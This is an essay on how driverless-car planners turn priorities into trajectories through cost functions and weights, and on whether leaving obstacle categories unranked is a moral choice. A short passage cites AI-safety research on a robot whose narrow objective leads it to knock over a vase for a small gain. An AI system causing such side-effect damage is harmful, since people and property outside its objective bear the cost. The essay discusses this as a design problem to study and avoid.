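# How driverless cars weigh one collision against another: who sets the costs, and whether refusing to set them is a choice

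## How driving software turns priorities into movement

In a driverless car, or autonomous vehicle, software steers, brakes and accelerates with no human at the controls. Several companies now sell rides in these cars, which the industry calls robotaxis. The industry leader, Waymo, began as a Google project in 2009, and its cars have covered more than 200 million driverless miles, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026).

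In almost all of that driving, some path exists that hits nothing, and the software takes it. Occasionally every available path carries some chance of a collision, and the paths differ in how large that chance is and in what the car would hit, such as a pedestrian, a parked van, a dog or a bin. The car will still take one of them, and which one depends on how heavily its design counts each outcome. Somebody set those weights, or left them unset, long before the car reached the street.

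### The trolley problem, and a driver that is a program

Much of the public discussion starts from a puzzle older than driverless cars. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Foot (1967) imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one track onto another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and anyone on the track the tram enters will die. Foot thought the driver should clearly steer towards the one man, because he will injure somebody whatever he does and should do the least injury he can. In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) gave the choice to a bystander. The driver has fainted, and the bystander can throw a switch to send the trolley towards the one man. A bystander who does nothing kills nobody and merely lets five people die, but Thomson held that the bystander may still throw the switch.

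Software fits neither role neatly. Nobody makes a choice during the crash, because a team wrote the instructions months earlier, for every car in the fleet and for people its members will never meet. The tram driver can plead that he had only a second to think. The philosopher Patrick Lin, quoted in *The folly of trolleys* (Roff, 2018), argues that programmers lack that excuse because they "do have the time to get it right", and so they bear more of the responsibility for bad outcomes.

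Roff thinks the trolley problem does more harm than good as a guide to cars. The tram driver makes one choice and knows exactly what each option will bring, whereas a car's software makes a long series of choices on incomplete information, each of which only shifts probabilities. No engineer can foresee the particular situation. Roff wants people to examine the objectives that engineers give these systems, because a system that learns by trial and error needs somebody to specify beforehand what counts as right. She is correct about the mechanics, but this moves the original difficulty from the moment of the crash to the writing of the objective. A designer still has to decide "explicitly or implicitly" what the system does when every option is bad, in the words of *Social Impact*, a section of the online AI textbook at artint.info.

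### From sensor data to a path

Engineers have conventionally built driving software as a chain of modules, each passing its results to the next. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) describe the usual order in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*. Cameras, radar and lidar (a scanner that measures distance with laser light) collect raw data, and the software works out where the car is by comparing that data with a stored map. A perception module then detects nearby objects, estimates their positions and speeds, and classifies each one into a category such as pedestrian, vehicle or static object. A prediction module forecasts where moving objects will go over the next several seconds.

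The planner uses those forecasts to score possible trajectories and pick the best. A trajectory is a path together with the car's speed at each point along it. Some planners list candidates and score them one by one, while others search mathematically for the best trajectory among all those the car could drive. A control module then converts the chosen trajectory into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes.

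Amazon Science's *How the Zoox robotaxi predicts everything everywhere all at once* describes prediction, the middle of this chain, in an earlier version of the robotaxi built by Zoox, which Amazon owns. The software draws the scene from above as an image with about 60 layers of information. One layer can mark whether a pedestrian is holding a phone, because people holding phones tend to behave differently. A trained network uses this image to predict a range of possible paths for every moving agent, including pet dogs, and assigns each path a probability. The forecasts reach about eight seconds ahead, and the system recalculates them every tenth of a second.

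Because of that repetition, a "decision" to hit something is a series of revised plans. A planner running at the same rate would produce twenty trajectories in the two seconds before an impact, each correcting the one before as the estimates improve. The early ones matter most because the car still has room to slow down or move over, and most of its useful options are gone by the time the situation looks like a trolley problem.

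### A number for every trajectory

To compare trajectories the planner needs a common scale, and a cost function supplies it: a formula that gives each trajectory a number, the lowest number winning. Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, begin with a car that only has to follow a desired line along the road. Choose N moments over the next few seconds, and for each moment i predict the distance e(i) between the car and the line. Square the distances, so that one large error costs more than several small ones with the same total, and add them up. A car that minimised this sum alone might work the steering constantly to stay on the line, which makes for a rough ride and wears out parts. So the formula also charges for every change in the steering angle δ between one moment and the next:

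J = C₁ · Σ e(i)² + C₂ · Σ |δ(j+1) − δ(j)|

J is the cost of the trajectory. C₁ and C₂ are weights, the numbers that fix how heavily each kind of outcome counts.

In an invented example, the planner compares two trajectories through a bend. The first follows the line closely, with squared errors totalling 1 square metre and steering changes totalling 10 degrees. The second drifts a little, with totals of 4 square metres and 4 degrees. If C₁ is 1 and C₂ is 0.2, the first costs 1 + 2 = 3 and the second costs 4 + 0.8 = 4.8, so the car takes the first. If C₂ is raised to 1, the costs become 11 and 8, so the car takes the second. Both trajectories cost 6 when C₂ is 0.5, and above that value the car drifts.

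The road and sensors are the same in these cases, but the car drives differently because one weight has changed. Doubling both weights would have no effect, since it would double every cost and leave their order the same. Only the ratio between the weights affects how the car drives, because it sets how much extra turning of the wheel the software will accept to keep the car closer to the line.

The designer could include collisions in the same sum by estimating the damage a trajectory would probably do to each road user and adding that to the cost. Gerdes and Thornton point out, however, that such an estimate would need a lot of information about the surrounding objects. A designer who mainly wants to protect the car's occupants might give little weight to hitting a pedestrian, because that generally hurts the occupants less than hitting another vehicle does. The choice of terms matters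 as much as the weights, because any outcome the designer leaves out of the formula has, in effect, a weight of zero.

### Limits, and what happens when they conflict

Some priorities are hard to express as weights in a sum. A designer could weight a collision a million times as heavily as a turn of the wheel, but Gerdes and Thornton warn that weights that far apart can upset the calculation and produce abrupt or extreme commands. They also obscure what the designer presumably means, which is that no amount of smooth steering makes up for running somebody over.

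A constraint expresses this more directly by setting a limit that no trajectory may break. The planner rules out every trajectory that breaks it and compares costs only among the rest. Physics imposes some constraints, since no car can brake harder or turn more tightly than its tyres and steering allow. Designers choose others, such as not crossing a double yellow line or keeping clear of other road users.

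Each added constraint makes it more likely that no trajectory will satisfy them all. An obstacle may appear too close for the car to stop, with an oncoming van in the next lane and a wall on the other side. Even when every trajectory breaks a limit, the planner has to return one rather than report that no solution exists, because the car keeps moving. At 50 kilometres an hour it covers nearly 14 metres every second, and its brakes and wheels will be in some position whether or not the planner has found an acceptable trajectory.

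Engineers commonly deal with this by using soft constraints, which are limits the car may break when it can't satisfy them all. The formula adds a penalty for each violation, equal to its size multiplied by a very large weight. If some trajectory respects every limit, the penalties keep the planner within the limits. If none does, the planner picks the trajectory with the smallest total penalty. Different limits can carry different penalties, so that the car crosses a lane marking before it hits a cyclist, and Gerdes and Thornton propose a ranking of this sort for collisions themselves. When every option is bad, the planner's choice therefore still depends on the weights that constraints seemed to replace.

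The same settings govern ordinary traffic. Gerdes and Thornton simulated a car on a two-lane road with a shoulder, approaching an obstacle that blocks its lane. The car can brake, pass on the left through the oncoming lane, or pass on the right along the shoulder. If the lane boundaries are strict constraints, the car stops and stays there, which makes the blockage bigger for the drivers behind it. If the boundaries are soft and the penalty for crossing the centre line is low, as would suit a stretch where overtaking is legal, the car passes on the left, but the constraint against hitting other vehicles still prevents this if anyone is coming. Where the view ahead is too short to pass safely on the left, a higher penalty on the centre line sends the car along the shoulder. Engineers have also run these algorithms on test vehicles.

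### Systems with no written formula

An end-to-end system does without most of this apparatus. A single network, trained as a whole, turns sensor data into a trajectory or directly into steering and acceleration commands. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe two stages of training. In the first, the network learns to imitate competent human drivers, adjusting itself until its predicted steering and acceleration match theirs in recorded journeys. In the second, reinforcement learning, it tries out behaviour, often in simulation, and receives rewards for results such as wider safety margins. Penalties applied during training can therefore shape the driving without appearing as a formula in the car.

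Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, explained why the company changed to this design in a conference talk, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025). He said modules were easier to debug, but "codifying human values is really difficult". His example is a puddle that a car can avoid only by moving into the oncoming lane. A written cost function would need one number for how unpleasant the puddle is and another for the risk of the oncoming lane, and the second would have to vary with how far the car can see. A person who sees that the road is empty knows at once that crossing over is fine. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* quotes a post in which Elluswamy called such cases "mini-trolley problems" and argued that a network trained on human driving learns human values along with the skill.

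This is persuasive for puddles, since many drivers have steered round one, but much weaker for unavoidable collisions. Imitation struggles where examples are sparse, as Nebot and Berrio Perez note, and people respond inconsistently in unusual situations. Recordings of a skilled driver choosing which of two people to hit must be very rare, and how someone steers in half a second of panic is poor evidence of what they value. The network will still produce some movement in such a case. Its priorities are then harder to find than a weight in a formula, though not wholly out of reach. Elluswamy described prompting the same network to output a list of the objects it detects or a plain-language explanation of a manoeuvre. Those outputs help engineers debug the system, but the car moves only in response to the control commands.

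### What the robotaxi companies run in 2026

Waymo's system belongs to neither type. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), its engineers train one large model end to end, but the model also produces an explicit description of objects and road layout that other software can check. The model generates trajectories, and a separate onboard layer verifies them. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that this layer tests every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. In the terms used above, constraints can overrule a learned planner. Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai told Axios that purely end-to-end systems had not met the company's safety bar at the scale it operates. He has a commercial interest in saying so, and Axios remarks that the standards Waymo recommends would favour the company with the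 longest record.

Zoox keeps closer to the conventional chain. *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026), a company text republished by CleanTechnica, lists the software's functions as localization, perception, prediction, planning and control. It also describes an independent collision checker that has its own perception and can intervene against a planned trajectory. A Zoox job posting, *Manager, Motion Planning*, lists experience with "costs" and "multi-objective formulations" as useful, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that Zoox's engineers still write cost functions.

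Tesla is the clearest example of an end-to-end robotaxi, judging by Elluswamy's talk. But Tesla's recruitment page, *AI & Robotics*, still describes 48 networks and algorithms that plan trajectories through a model of the surroundings, though the page may be out of date. In China, Baidu describes the current system at Apollo, its driverless-car arm, as a large driving model combined with a safety architecture, which sounds closer to Waymo's arrangement than to Tesla's. Wayve, a developer that licenses no hand-built chain of modules, trains a single model for the entire driving task, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*.

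Zoox publishes the measure it uses to approve new software for the road, which is the estimated number of miles per collision, per injury and per death, counting harm to everyone involved. This standard applies to the whole fleet. Neither Zoox's framework nor Waymo's two posts give the penalties a planner assigns to hitting different kinds of objects.

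## What a car does when it is not told to tell obstacles apart

A company can avoid setting different penalties for different obstacles by writing a cost function that treats them all the same. The car's perception module may still classify what it detects, because the car needs to predict that a pedestrian, unlike a bin, may step sideways. But the category doesn't affect the cost of a collision, so the company doesn't have to specify how much worse it is to hit a person than a bin. The planner still returns a trajectory, and if the car can't avoid a collision, that trajectory will hit one or the other.

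### A scene with fixed numbers

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h when something appears in its lane, nine metres away by the time the brakes take hold. Braking hard on a dry road, at 8 metres per second squared, the car needs about twelve metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 25 km/h. Its only alternative is to swerve onto the shoulder, where something else is standing. Steering uses some of the tyres' grip, leaving less for braking. If the car brakes only two-thirds as hard while it turns, it hits the object on the shoulder at about 35 km/h.

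The planner scores each collision with a simple formula:

cost = weight × speed²

Speed is in kilometres per hour, and the formula squares it because a moving car's energy grows with the square of its speed. In case 1, a pedestrian is in the lane and a bin is on the shoulder. In case 2, their positions are swapped.

If the planner ignores categories, every weight is 1. In both cases, staying in the lane costs 25² = 625 and swerving costs 35² = 1,225, so the car stays in its lane. It hits the pedestrian in case 1 and the bin in case 2. Now suppose the designers give a pedestrian a weight of 100 and a bin a weight of 1.

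| | Cost of staying in lane | Cost of swerving | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, no categories | 625 | 1,225 | Hits the pedestrian at 25 km/h |
| Case 2, no categories | 625 | 1,225 | Hits the bin at 25 km/h |
| Case 1, weights 100 and 1 | 62,500 | 1,225 | Hits the bin at 35 km/h |
| Case 2, weights 100 and 1 | 625 | 122,500 | Hits the bin at 25 km/h |

Both designs do the same thing in case 2, where the slower collision also spares the pedestrian. They differ in case 1, where sparing the pedestrian means hitting the bin harder.

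### The implicit weight

Call the pedestrian's weight P and the bin's weight B. In case 1, staying in the lane costs 625P and swerving costs 1,225B. The two are equal when

P / B = 1,225 / 625 = 1.96

which is the ratio of the two speeds, squared. If a pedestrian counts for more than 1.96 bins, the car swerves. If a pedestrian counts for less, it stays in its lane, exactly as it does with no categories at all. Somebody watching case 1 could not tell a planner that ignores categories from one whose designers had decided that a pedestrian matters 1.9 times as much as a bin, or only as much.

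Case 2 sets a lower limit on the ratio of P to B. The car stays in its lane as long as 625B is less than 1,225P, which is true whenever the ratio is above 0.51. In both cases, then, a car that does not classify obstacles behaves the same way as one that uses any ratio between 0.51 and 1.96.

That range still allows a pedestrian somewhat more weight than a bin, but other scenes narrow it. If the swerving car would hit the shoulder object at 26 km/h instead of 35, the limits become 0.92 and 1.08, and the planner without categories still drives into the pedestrian because that impact is 1 km/h slower. The range narrows further as the two speeds get closer. Only a ratio of exactly 1 reproduces what this planner does in every scene a fleet might meet, so the planner implicitly gives a pedestrian the same weight as a bin.

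This conclusion is about the car's behaviour, and its designers may hold no such view of pedestrians. They may have left the weights out because they distrusted their classifier or thought the situation too unlikely to spend time on. Whether an unwritten ranking deserves the same blame as a written one is a separate moral question. The calculation shows only that the outcome was still determined without the weights.

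### Braking by rule, or tossing a coin

A designer could drop the comparison and have the car always brake in its lane. In the scene above, the car would then move the same way as it does with the planner without categories, so the same range of ratios describes its behavior.

The two designs behave differently in other cases. If the shoulder is empty, even a planner without categories swerves, because it would hit nothing there, whereas a car that always brakes in its lane hits the pedestrian. The designs can also differ if the object on the shoulder is further away, so that the swerving car would reach it at only 20 km/h. Under the formula, the car then stays in its lane in case 1 only if the ratio of the weights is below 0.64, and in case 2 only if it is above 1.56. No single pair of weights can satisfy both conditions. To reproduce the always-brake rule, the cost function would need another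 term, a penalty for leaving the lane that is larger than the cost of any collision. The rule ranks obstacles by where they are instead of what they are, so it protects people beside the car over people in front of it.

Someone still has to set the odds of a coin toss at one half, though it seems more impartial because it favours neither the lane nor the shoulder. Suppose a fleet meets each case 100 times. The planner without categories hits 100 pedestrians, all at 25 km/h. The coin toss also leads to about 100 pedestrian collisions, but about half happen at 35 km/h, so pedestrians do worse. With weights of 100 and 1, the fleet hits no pedestrians. No pair of weights makes the planner act like a coin toss, because the two costs would have to be equal in both cases, and that happens at a weight ratio of 1.96 in case 1 but 0.51 in case 2.

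Braking by rule has a further advantage over the coin if pedestrians are more often beside the road than in front of the car, as they usually are on a street with pavements. With 20 instances of case 1 and 180 of case 2, the rule hits 20 pedestrians and the coin about 100. This is a good reason to prefer the rule, but it depends on a judgement that pedestrians are what the rule should spare.

### What an objective leaves out

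The same pattern appears well beyond cars. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagine a robot that earns a reward for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in its way, the robot will probably knock it over, because the reward doesn't depend on the vase. They write that an objective covering only one aspect of the surroundings "implicitly expresses indifference" to the rest. The system may do a great deal of damage to those other things for "even a tiny advantage" in the one it counts. In case 1, the advantage is an impact 10 km/h slower, and the objective ignores the difference between a person and a bin.

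A system ignores whatever its designer leaves out. The planner in the running example counts collisions and slows them where it can, so it ignores only who or what the car hits.

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) apply this point to driving. One of their eight checks for reward and cost functions is to look for desired outcomes that the function leaves out, since these won't affect the score. They treat failing this check as a warning, which seems right, because driving affects passengers, other drivers, pedestrians, cyclists, residents and the climate, and no formula will include everything. Amodei and colleagues acknowledge that the designer of their robot can penalise breaking the vase but probably can't list everything else it might break. Some omissions are unavoidable, but the failure to tell obstacles apart is easy to foresee.

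A designer can't avoid weighing collisions by measuring the car against a default of doing nothing, because doing nothing also has consequences. Amodei and colleagues point out that for a robot, "suddenly ceasing your course of action may be anything but passive", as when it is carrying something heavy. Releasing the controls of a car at 50 km/h lets it roll on into whatever is ahead, and braking hard affects the driver behind.

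Saying that the engineers never programmed a dilemma doesn't help either. Chris Gerdes, the Stanford engineer whose planner with Thornton appeared in the previous section, discusses this defence in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023). His example is responsibility-sensitive safety, a set of rules that keep enough distance around the car that nobody would collide if everyone obeyed them. The rules don't cover unavoidable collisions, but the car "would nevertheless behave in some way", whether by design or as a by-product. Gerdes thinks manufacturers can fairly say that they don't program trolley problems, but that the public can still fairly ask what the car would do in one.

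### The objection that it never happens

Many people who build or study these cars think the trolley problem is a distraction. Brad Templeton, a consultant on self-driving cars, guesses in Robohub's *Letting policymakers handle the trolley problem* (2016) that a real choice of whom to kill comes up once every 100 billion miles, or about 30 times a year in all US driving. Waymo's cars have driven 200 million miles without a driver, a five-hundredth of that distance.

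*Driverless Cars and Human Error* (Defant, 2026) gives the US road death rate for 2024 as 1.19 per 100 million vehicle miles. If Templeton is roughly right about how rare dilemmas are, there are about 1,200 ordinary road deaths for every dilemma. Assuming one life is at stake in each dilemma, engineers would save more people by preventing 0.1% of ordinary deaths than by answering every dilemma perfectly.

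Templeton adds that a car that must weigh two pedestrians against three needs sensors and software that can count them reliably, which today's driving seldom requires. Developers also put nearly all their effort into driving where the car is supposed to be, so it will have less information about the pavement than about its lane. If the cars are safer than human drivers, any delay to their release while developers build these abilities will mean more deaths. He expects most developers to "punt" and keep the car in its right of way, and he accepts that it will then run over people who have run into the road.

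David Twohig, who has worked for Waymo, goes further and calls the dilemma a myth, according to Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (August 2026). On this account, a driverless car could in theory always prevent an accident. The outlet's own summary adds "Vraiment?" ("Really?"), and the doubt is justified. A Waymo car struck a child in January 2026, as Defant mentions. Waymo itself expects worse at some point. Streetsblog USA's *The False ‘Trolley Problem’ At the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025) reports that the company has said it has a "plan" for when one of its cars kills someone. These facts don't show that a planner has ever had to pick between two victims, but they do rule out the idea that driverless cars no longer hit people.

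Roff makes a different version of the objection, arguing that a system that learns from experience would need hundreds or thousands of practice dilemmas before it responded reliably to one. Basl and Behrends, in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, present this problem as an argument between two programmers. One wants half of the training data to consist of unavoidable crashes because so much is at stake in them. The other wants none because training on crashes could make the car worse at ordinary driving and so cause more crashes.

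Basl and Behrends think the second programmer could be right, even if both want to save as many lives as possible. A car trained in this way "will still generate behaviors" in a crash, and it might veer into five people to avoid one. The programmers could regret that and still have made the better choice, because the car would crash so seldom. This is a stronger defence of omission than the claim that nobody is choosing anything. Basl and Behrends accept that leaving crashes out of training affects what the car does in one, but argue that the number of people saved elsewhere could justify this. To know whether this defence works for a given car, its makers would have to measure how much ordinary safety the car loses when it is trained for crashes. For pedestrians and bins the loss may well be small, since the car already distinguishes them to predict how they will move.

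### The case for braking

Andrew Chatham, a Google engineer, said in 2016 that the answer to these puzzles is "almost always 'slam on the brakes'". Davnall (2019) quotes him in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* and explains the physics. A tyre has limited grip, which braking and steering share. If together they need more grip than the tyre has, it starts to slide, and a sliding tyre grips less than a rolling one. A car that swerves must therefore brake less or risk a skid.

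Davnall cites research in which a pedestrian's risk of death was more than five times as high at 50 km/h as at 30 km/h. Squaring the speeds gives a factor of only 2.8, so the formula in the running example probably understates the benefit of slowing down. A skidding car may spin and be hit on its side, where the occupants have less protection. At 30 miles an hour, a driver's risk of death is 3% in a frontal impact and 25% when another vehicle strikes the side. Davnall concludes that braking in a straight line is always the least risky course when only one vehicle is involved.

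Her argument exposes a weakness in the running example, which assumes that a swerve works. Suppose instead that in case 1 the swerving car skids with probability q and hits the pedestrian anyway, at 35 km/h. With weights of 100 and 1, swerving then has an expected cost of

122,500q + 1,225(1 − q)

against 62,500 for braking. Braking is cheaper once q exceeds about 0.51. A much higher weight for the pedestrian barely moves that figure, because the pedestrian is now at risk on both paths. So the swerve would have to fail about half the time before braking became the better option, on this narrow accounting.

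Davnall would say that this accounting is too narrow, and she has a point. It leaves out the person hidden behind the bin, the kerb that tips the car over, and the pedestrian who jumps the same way as the car. If enough of these risks are included, braking becomes the better choice at a much lower q. Engineers can test how often controlled emergency swerves go wrong, and the rate may be different for a computer that senses its tyres' limits than for a frightened driver.

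Much of Davnall's case also rests on what the car can't detect. It can't detect whether someone is drunk, has a criminal record or is physically frail, and it may miscount a crowd. These limits are good reasons to keep such things out of the weights, but they are less persuasive reasons to treat a person and a bin alike, because the two differ in shape and movement. Davnall accepts that a radical difference in what the car would hit could outweigh the danger of swerving, if the car could recognise it. She thus recommends braking because she has compared the outcomes and found that braking is usually better, which doesn't show that the comparison was unnecessary.

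### Small risks on every journey

Ordinary driving contains the same trade-off as crash dilemmas on a much smaller scale, though *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* is right that the dilemmas "do not capture the ordinary complexity of driving". The philosopher Patrick Lin, quoted in Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*, expects the core problem to arise "many times a day" without the dramatic crash. Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers behind a well-known online survey of crash dilemmas, points out in Prospect's *Driverless cars and a new kind of trolley problem* that a car's position in its lane and the way it overtakes change the risks for cyclists, passengers and pedestrians.

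Speed does this too, because a lower speed protects people outside the car but makes the passengers' trip longer. At 40 km/h, the car in the running example would have stopped more than a metre short of the obstacle and would not have had to choose between collisions. The setting that mattered was how fast to drive on a street where things can appear nine metres ahead.

Such a trade can't be seen in any single journey. *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2019) compares it to fitting a bull bar, a rigid metal frame on the front of a vehicle. The frame protects the vehicle but makes its front more dangerous to anyone it hits. An owner who fits one hasn't chosen a victim, and most bull bars never touch a pedestrian, but across a whole country's traffic more pedestrians get hurt.

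Lane position works the same way. In an invented example, a driverless car passes between a cyclist on its right and another car on its left, with two metres of spare room to divide between them. The chance of a collision on either side is one in a million when the gap is 1 metre, and it falls with the square of the gap. If the fleet makes 100 million such passes down the middle, it will hit about 100 cyclists and 100 cars. If it leaves the cyclist 1.2 metres and the other car 0.8, it will hit about 69 cyclists and 156 cars, which is 31 fewer cyclists but 25 more collisions in total.

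A planner that minimised weighted collisions would pick those gaps if it counted a collision with a cyclist as about 3.4 times as bad as one with a car. If it counted them equally, it would drive down the middle. Driving down the middle therefore implies a weight of 1, even though it looks neutral, and the same is true of a planner that doesn't sort obstacles into categories. Horasis' *The ethics of autonomous driving* describes an experiment on this choice by researchers in Ingolstadt, Germany. The researchers told participants that any collision would kill everyone involved and that its probability depended only on distance. Participants then placed a driverless car between two other vehicles, while the researchers varied the number of people in each vehicle and whether it was a car or a bicycle.

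*Controlling vehicle lateral lane positioning* (Dolgov and Urmson, 2013), a patent assigned to Google, describes software that decides how much sideways room to leave for each object and how much weight to give each gap when the car can't keep them all. Trucks get more room than small cars because they may wobble. Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcycles get a wide gap because a collision would have "more severe consequences". With a truck on one side and a small car on the other, the vehicle moves off centre towards the small car. Over enough miles, that would give people in small cars slightly more collisions and truck drivers slightly fewer, without either group being consulted.

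The patent also covers spaces too narrow for the car to keep every minimum gap. The software may then override one gap, rank the gaps by the characteristics of the objects, or drive down the middle and violate the minimum on both sides. It can treat the gap to a pedestrian as a strict constraint and the gap to a guard rail or a small vehicle as a soft one. A patent describes what a system could do, so this doesn't establish how Waymo's cars drive now. It does show that engineers saw weighing one obstacle against another as a practical question, even when no crash is imminent.

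Without object types, such a system would still treat obstacles unequally, because it would still use their size and speed. A truck or a fast car would still get a wide gap, and a slow cyclist, being small, would get less room than either. In this design, cyclists get extra space largely because the software recognises them as cyclists.

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles (2022)* compares three planners in 2,000 simulated scenarios: a standard one that ignores risk, a selfish one that minimises only the car's own risk, and one that considers everybody's risk. Considering risk explicitly lowered it for all road users, and other people, especially vulnerable road users, faced significantly lower risks with the third planner. The simulated accidents broadly agreed with the estimated risks, though there were few of them. These results suggest that leaving harm out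 of the formula doesn't spread it evenly, but they are only indirect evidence about a car that treats a cyclist and a bin alike, because the standard planner ignored risk altogether, not just the categories of obstacle.

How much this matters on real roads is harder to say. Critics of the trolley problem are right that the total number of crashes should come first, and driverless cars are doing well by that measure. San Vicente (2026) reports in *3,1 fois moins d'accidents* that the US insurance industry's road-safety institute found Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers. But the total doesn't show which road users benefited. Suppose human drivers would have had 100 crashes, 20 of them with cyclists, and the driverless fleet has 32. Cyclists have gained about as much as everyone else if 6 of those 32 crashes involve them, but nothing if 20 do.

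## Whether leaving the ranking unmade is morally a choice

A planner that ignores categories treats a pedestrian like a bin, whatever its designers think of pedestrians. Critics sometimes conclude that these designers have chosen by refusing to choose. That conclusion runs three claims together:

- Refusing to rank obstacles has effects that designers can foresee.
- Refusing to rank them is itself a decision.
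- Refusing to rank them is as open to blame as ranking them.

Two invented companies both sell cars that give every obstacle the same weight, but only one of them decided to do so. Both fleets therefore hit the pedestrian in case 1 of the running example, where a pedestrian is in the lane and a bin is on the shoulder. Engineers at Company A tried separate weights, but the perception module misclassified bins as people, and people as bins, so often that the car sometimes swerved away from a bin and into a pedestrian. They estimated that separate weights would injure more people than they saved, so they left the weights equal and wrote down their reasons. At Company B, nobody raised the question of whether to use separate weights.

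Both fleets have the same effects on pedestrians, and both companies could have foreseen them. Only Company A made a decision, yet Company B looks more blameworthy. A company can therefore deserve blame without having decided anything, and deciding to leave the weights equal does not by itself make a company blameworthy.

Company B's ignorance would be hard to believe today. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, dates the press's interest in crash dilemmas to around 2015, and every serious developer must have heard of them since. Once somebody raises the question and the team moves on, leaving the weights equal is a decision in the ordinary sense, though it may or may not be a bad one.

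### From a foreseeable pattern to an answerable designer

The argument for holding designers responsible is that the car will do something when it can't avoid a collision, and its designers can foresee the pattern of what it will do and could have made that pattern different.

A car travelling at 50 km/h will do something, but some effects of its design are easier to foresee than others. No designer can know that a particular woman will step into a particular street, but anyone who reads a cost function that weights people and bins equally can see that the car will hit a person to avoid a slightly faster collision with a bin. The effects of lane position are harder to foresee. If a setting leads to a few dozen extra collisions with cyclists in 100 million passes, only a large simulation or years of records will reveal it. An end-to-end system has no formula to read, so its designers have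 to discover its priorities by testing. A company that could run those tests and doesn't can hardly claim ignorance as an excuse, except for a pattern that no reasonable test would have found.

That designers could have made the car behave differently matters only if they could have done so without making it worse at something more important. Company A could have typed in another number, but not without making the car worse in this way. Basl and Behrends rely on the same consideration when they defend a programmer who leaves crashes out of the training data.

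The conclusion is ambiguous, because "answering for" something can mean owing people an explanation or deserving blame. The premises show that the company owes an explanation. If it foresaw a pattern of injuries and had an alternative, it can't tell an injured pedestrian that it had no control over the matter. But its explanation may be a good one, so showing that it deserves blame requires the further premise that it had no good reason for leaving the weights equal. Most of the real disagreement is about that premise.

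### Whether a car can merely let someone die

One possible reason is that killing is worse than letting die. If so, designers who make a car swerve into somebody may do something worse than designers who leave it in its lane, even when the same number of people die.

Thomson's bystander can use this defence, because he merely lets the five die if he leaves the switch alone, but Foot's tram driver can't, because he kills whoever his tram hits.

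Thomson at first still allowed the bystander to throw the switch. She changed her mind in "Turning the Trolley" (2008), which, according to Oxford University Press's summary, adds a third option of turning the trolley towards himself. *Trolley Cases and Autonomy Violation* (Simkulet, 2023) reports that Thomson thought the bystander may decline to turn the trolley on himself. But if he declines, she thought it would be indecent to turn it on the worker, because he would be forcing on someone else a sacrifice that he was unwilling to make.

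Thomson inferred that the bystander may not turn the trolley in the original case either. Shaver (2011) explains in *Thomson's Trolley Switch* that this removes the puzzle of why someone may turn a trolley into one person to save five but may not push one person in front of it, since on her view both are wrong. In a lecture on the problem, Kamm (2024) describes Thomson's new view as resting on the distinction between killing and letting die.

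Shaver and Simkulet both criticise the argument. One weakness is that a person's right to save his own life may be a special permission to favour himself. If it is, we can infer little from his refusal to die about how he should choose between strangers.

Still, the three options fit cars fairly well. A car might hit the pedestrian in front of it, swerve into a person on the pavement, or swerve into a wall and injure its own passengers. According to *To crash or swerve?* (2018), a release from the Society for Risk Analysis, earlier surveys found that people approve of cars that sacrifice their passengers to save more lives, but want their own car to put its passengers first. By Thomson's reasoning, passengers who refuse to be sacrificed can't ask the person on the pavement to take their place.

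Whether her argument helps a designer depends on whether the car is more like the driver or the bystander. In the running example it is plainly like the driver. Only the car endangers the pedestrian, and if it hits her, nobody would say that it had failed to rescue her. Davnall adds that the usual trolley cases offer the option of doing nothing, whereas a driverless car will brake in any emergency. It can brake in a straight line or while steering, and both are actions.

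The company built the driverless car, put it on the street and charges for the ride, whereas the bystander in the trolley problem has nothing to do with the runaway trolley. This difference weakens a designer's possible reply that the engineers aren't driving and are as removed from the crash as the bystander is from the trolley.

The distinction between killing and letting die makes more sense when the danger comes from outside the car. Davnall repeats an example from the philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids, in which a heavy truck leaves its lane and heads for a car with five passengers. The car can escape only by mounting the pavement and killing an elderly pedestrian. If it stays on the road, the truck kills the passengers, and the car's makers could plausibly say that they let the five die rather than killed them.

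Habla, Kataria and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of 1,317 people in Sweden for *Should it stay, or swerve?* (2024). In the scenario, a rock falls in front of a driverless car, which can carry on into the rock and kill its passengers, or swerve and kill the pedestrians on a crossing. Each person made ten choices, with one to five passengers and one to five pedestrians. When nobody was to blame, respondents sacrificed the passengers in 78% of choices. On average, they wanted the car to swerve into a single pedestrian only if it was carrying about four or more passengers, but to carry on if there was a second pedestrian.

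These answers fit a simple formula. Each death counts as 1, swerving into people who were not in the way adds a fixed penalty of between 2 and 3, and the car takes the option with the lower total. With three passengers and one pedestrian, the total is 3 for carrying on and between 3 and 4 for swerving, so the car carries on. With four passengers it swerves, and with four passengers and two pedestrians it carries on again. The penalty might represent the difference between killing and letting die, or it might equally represent a belief that passengers accept some risk by getting into a car. The survey can't separate the two, because staying on course always killed the passengers. The penalty also depended on the circumstances. If the pedestrians were jaywalking, two passengers were enough to make the average respondent indifferent, but it took six passengers if swerving meant sacrificing one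 child.

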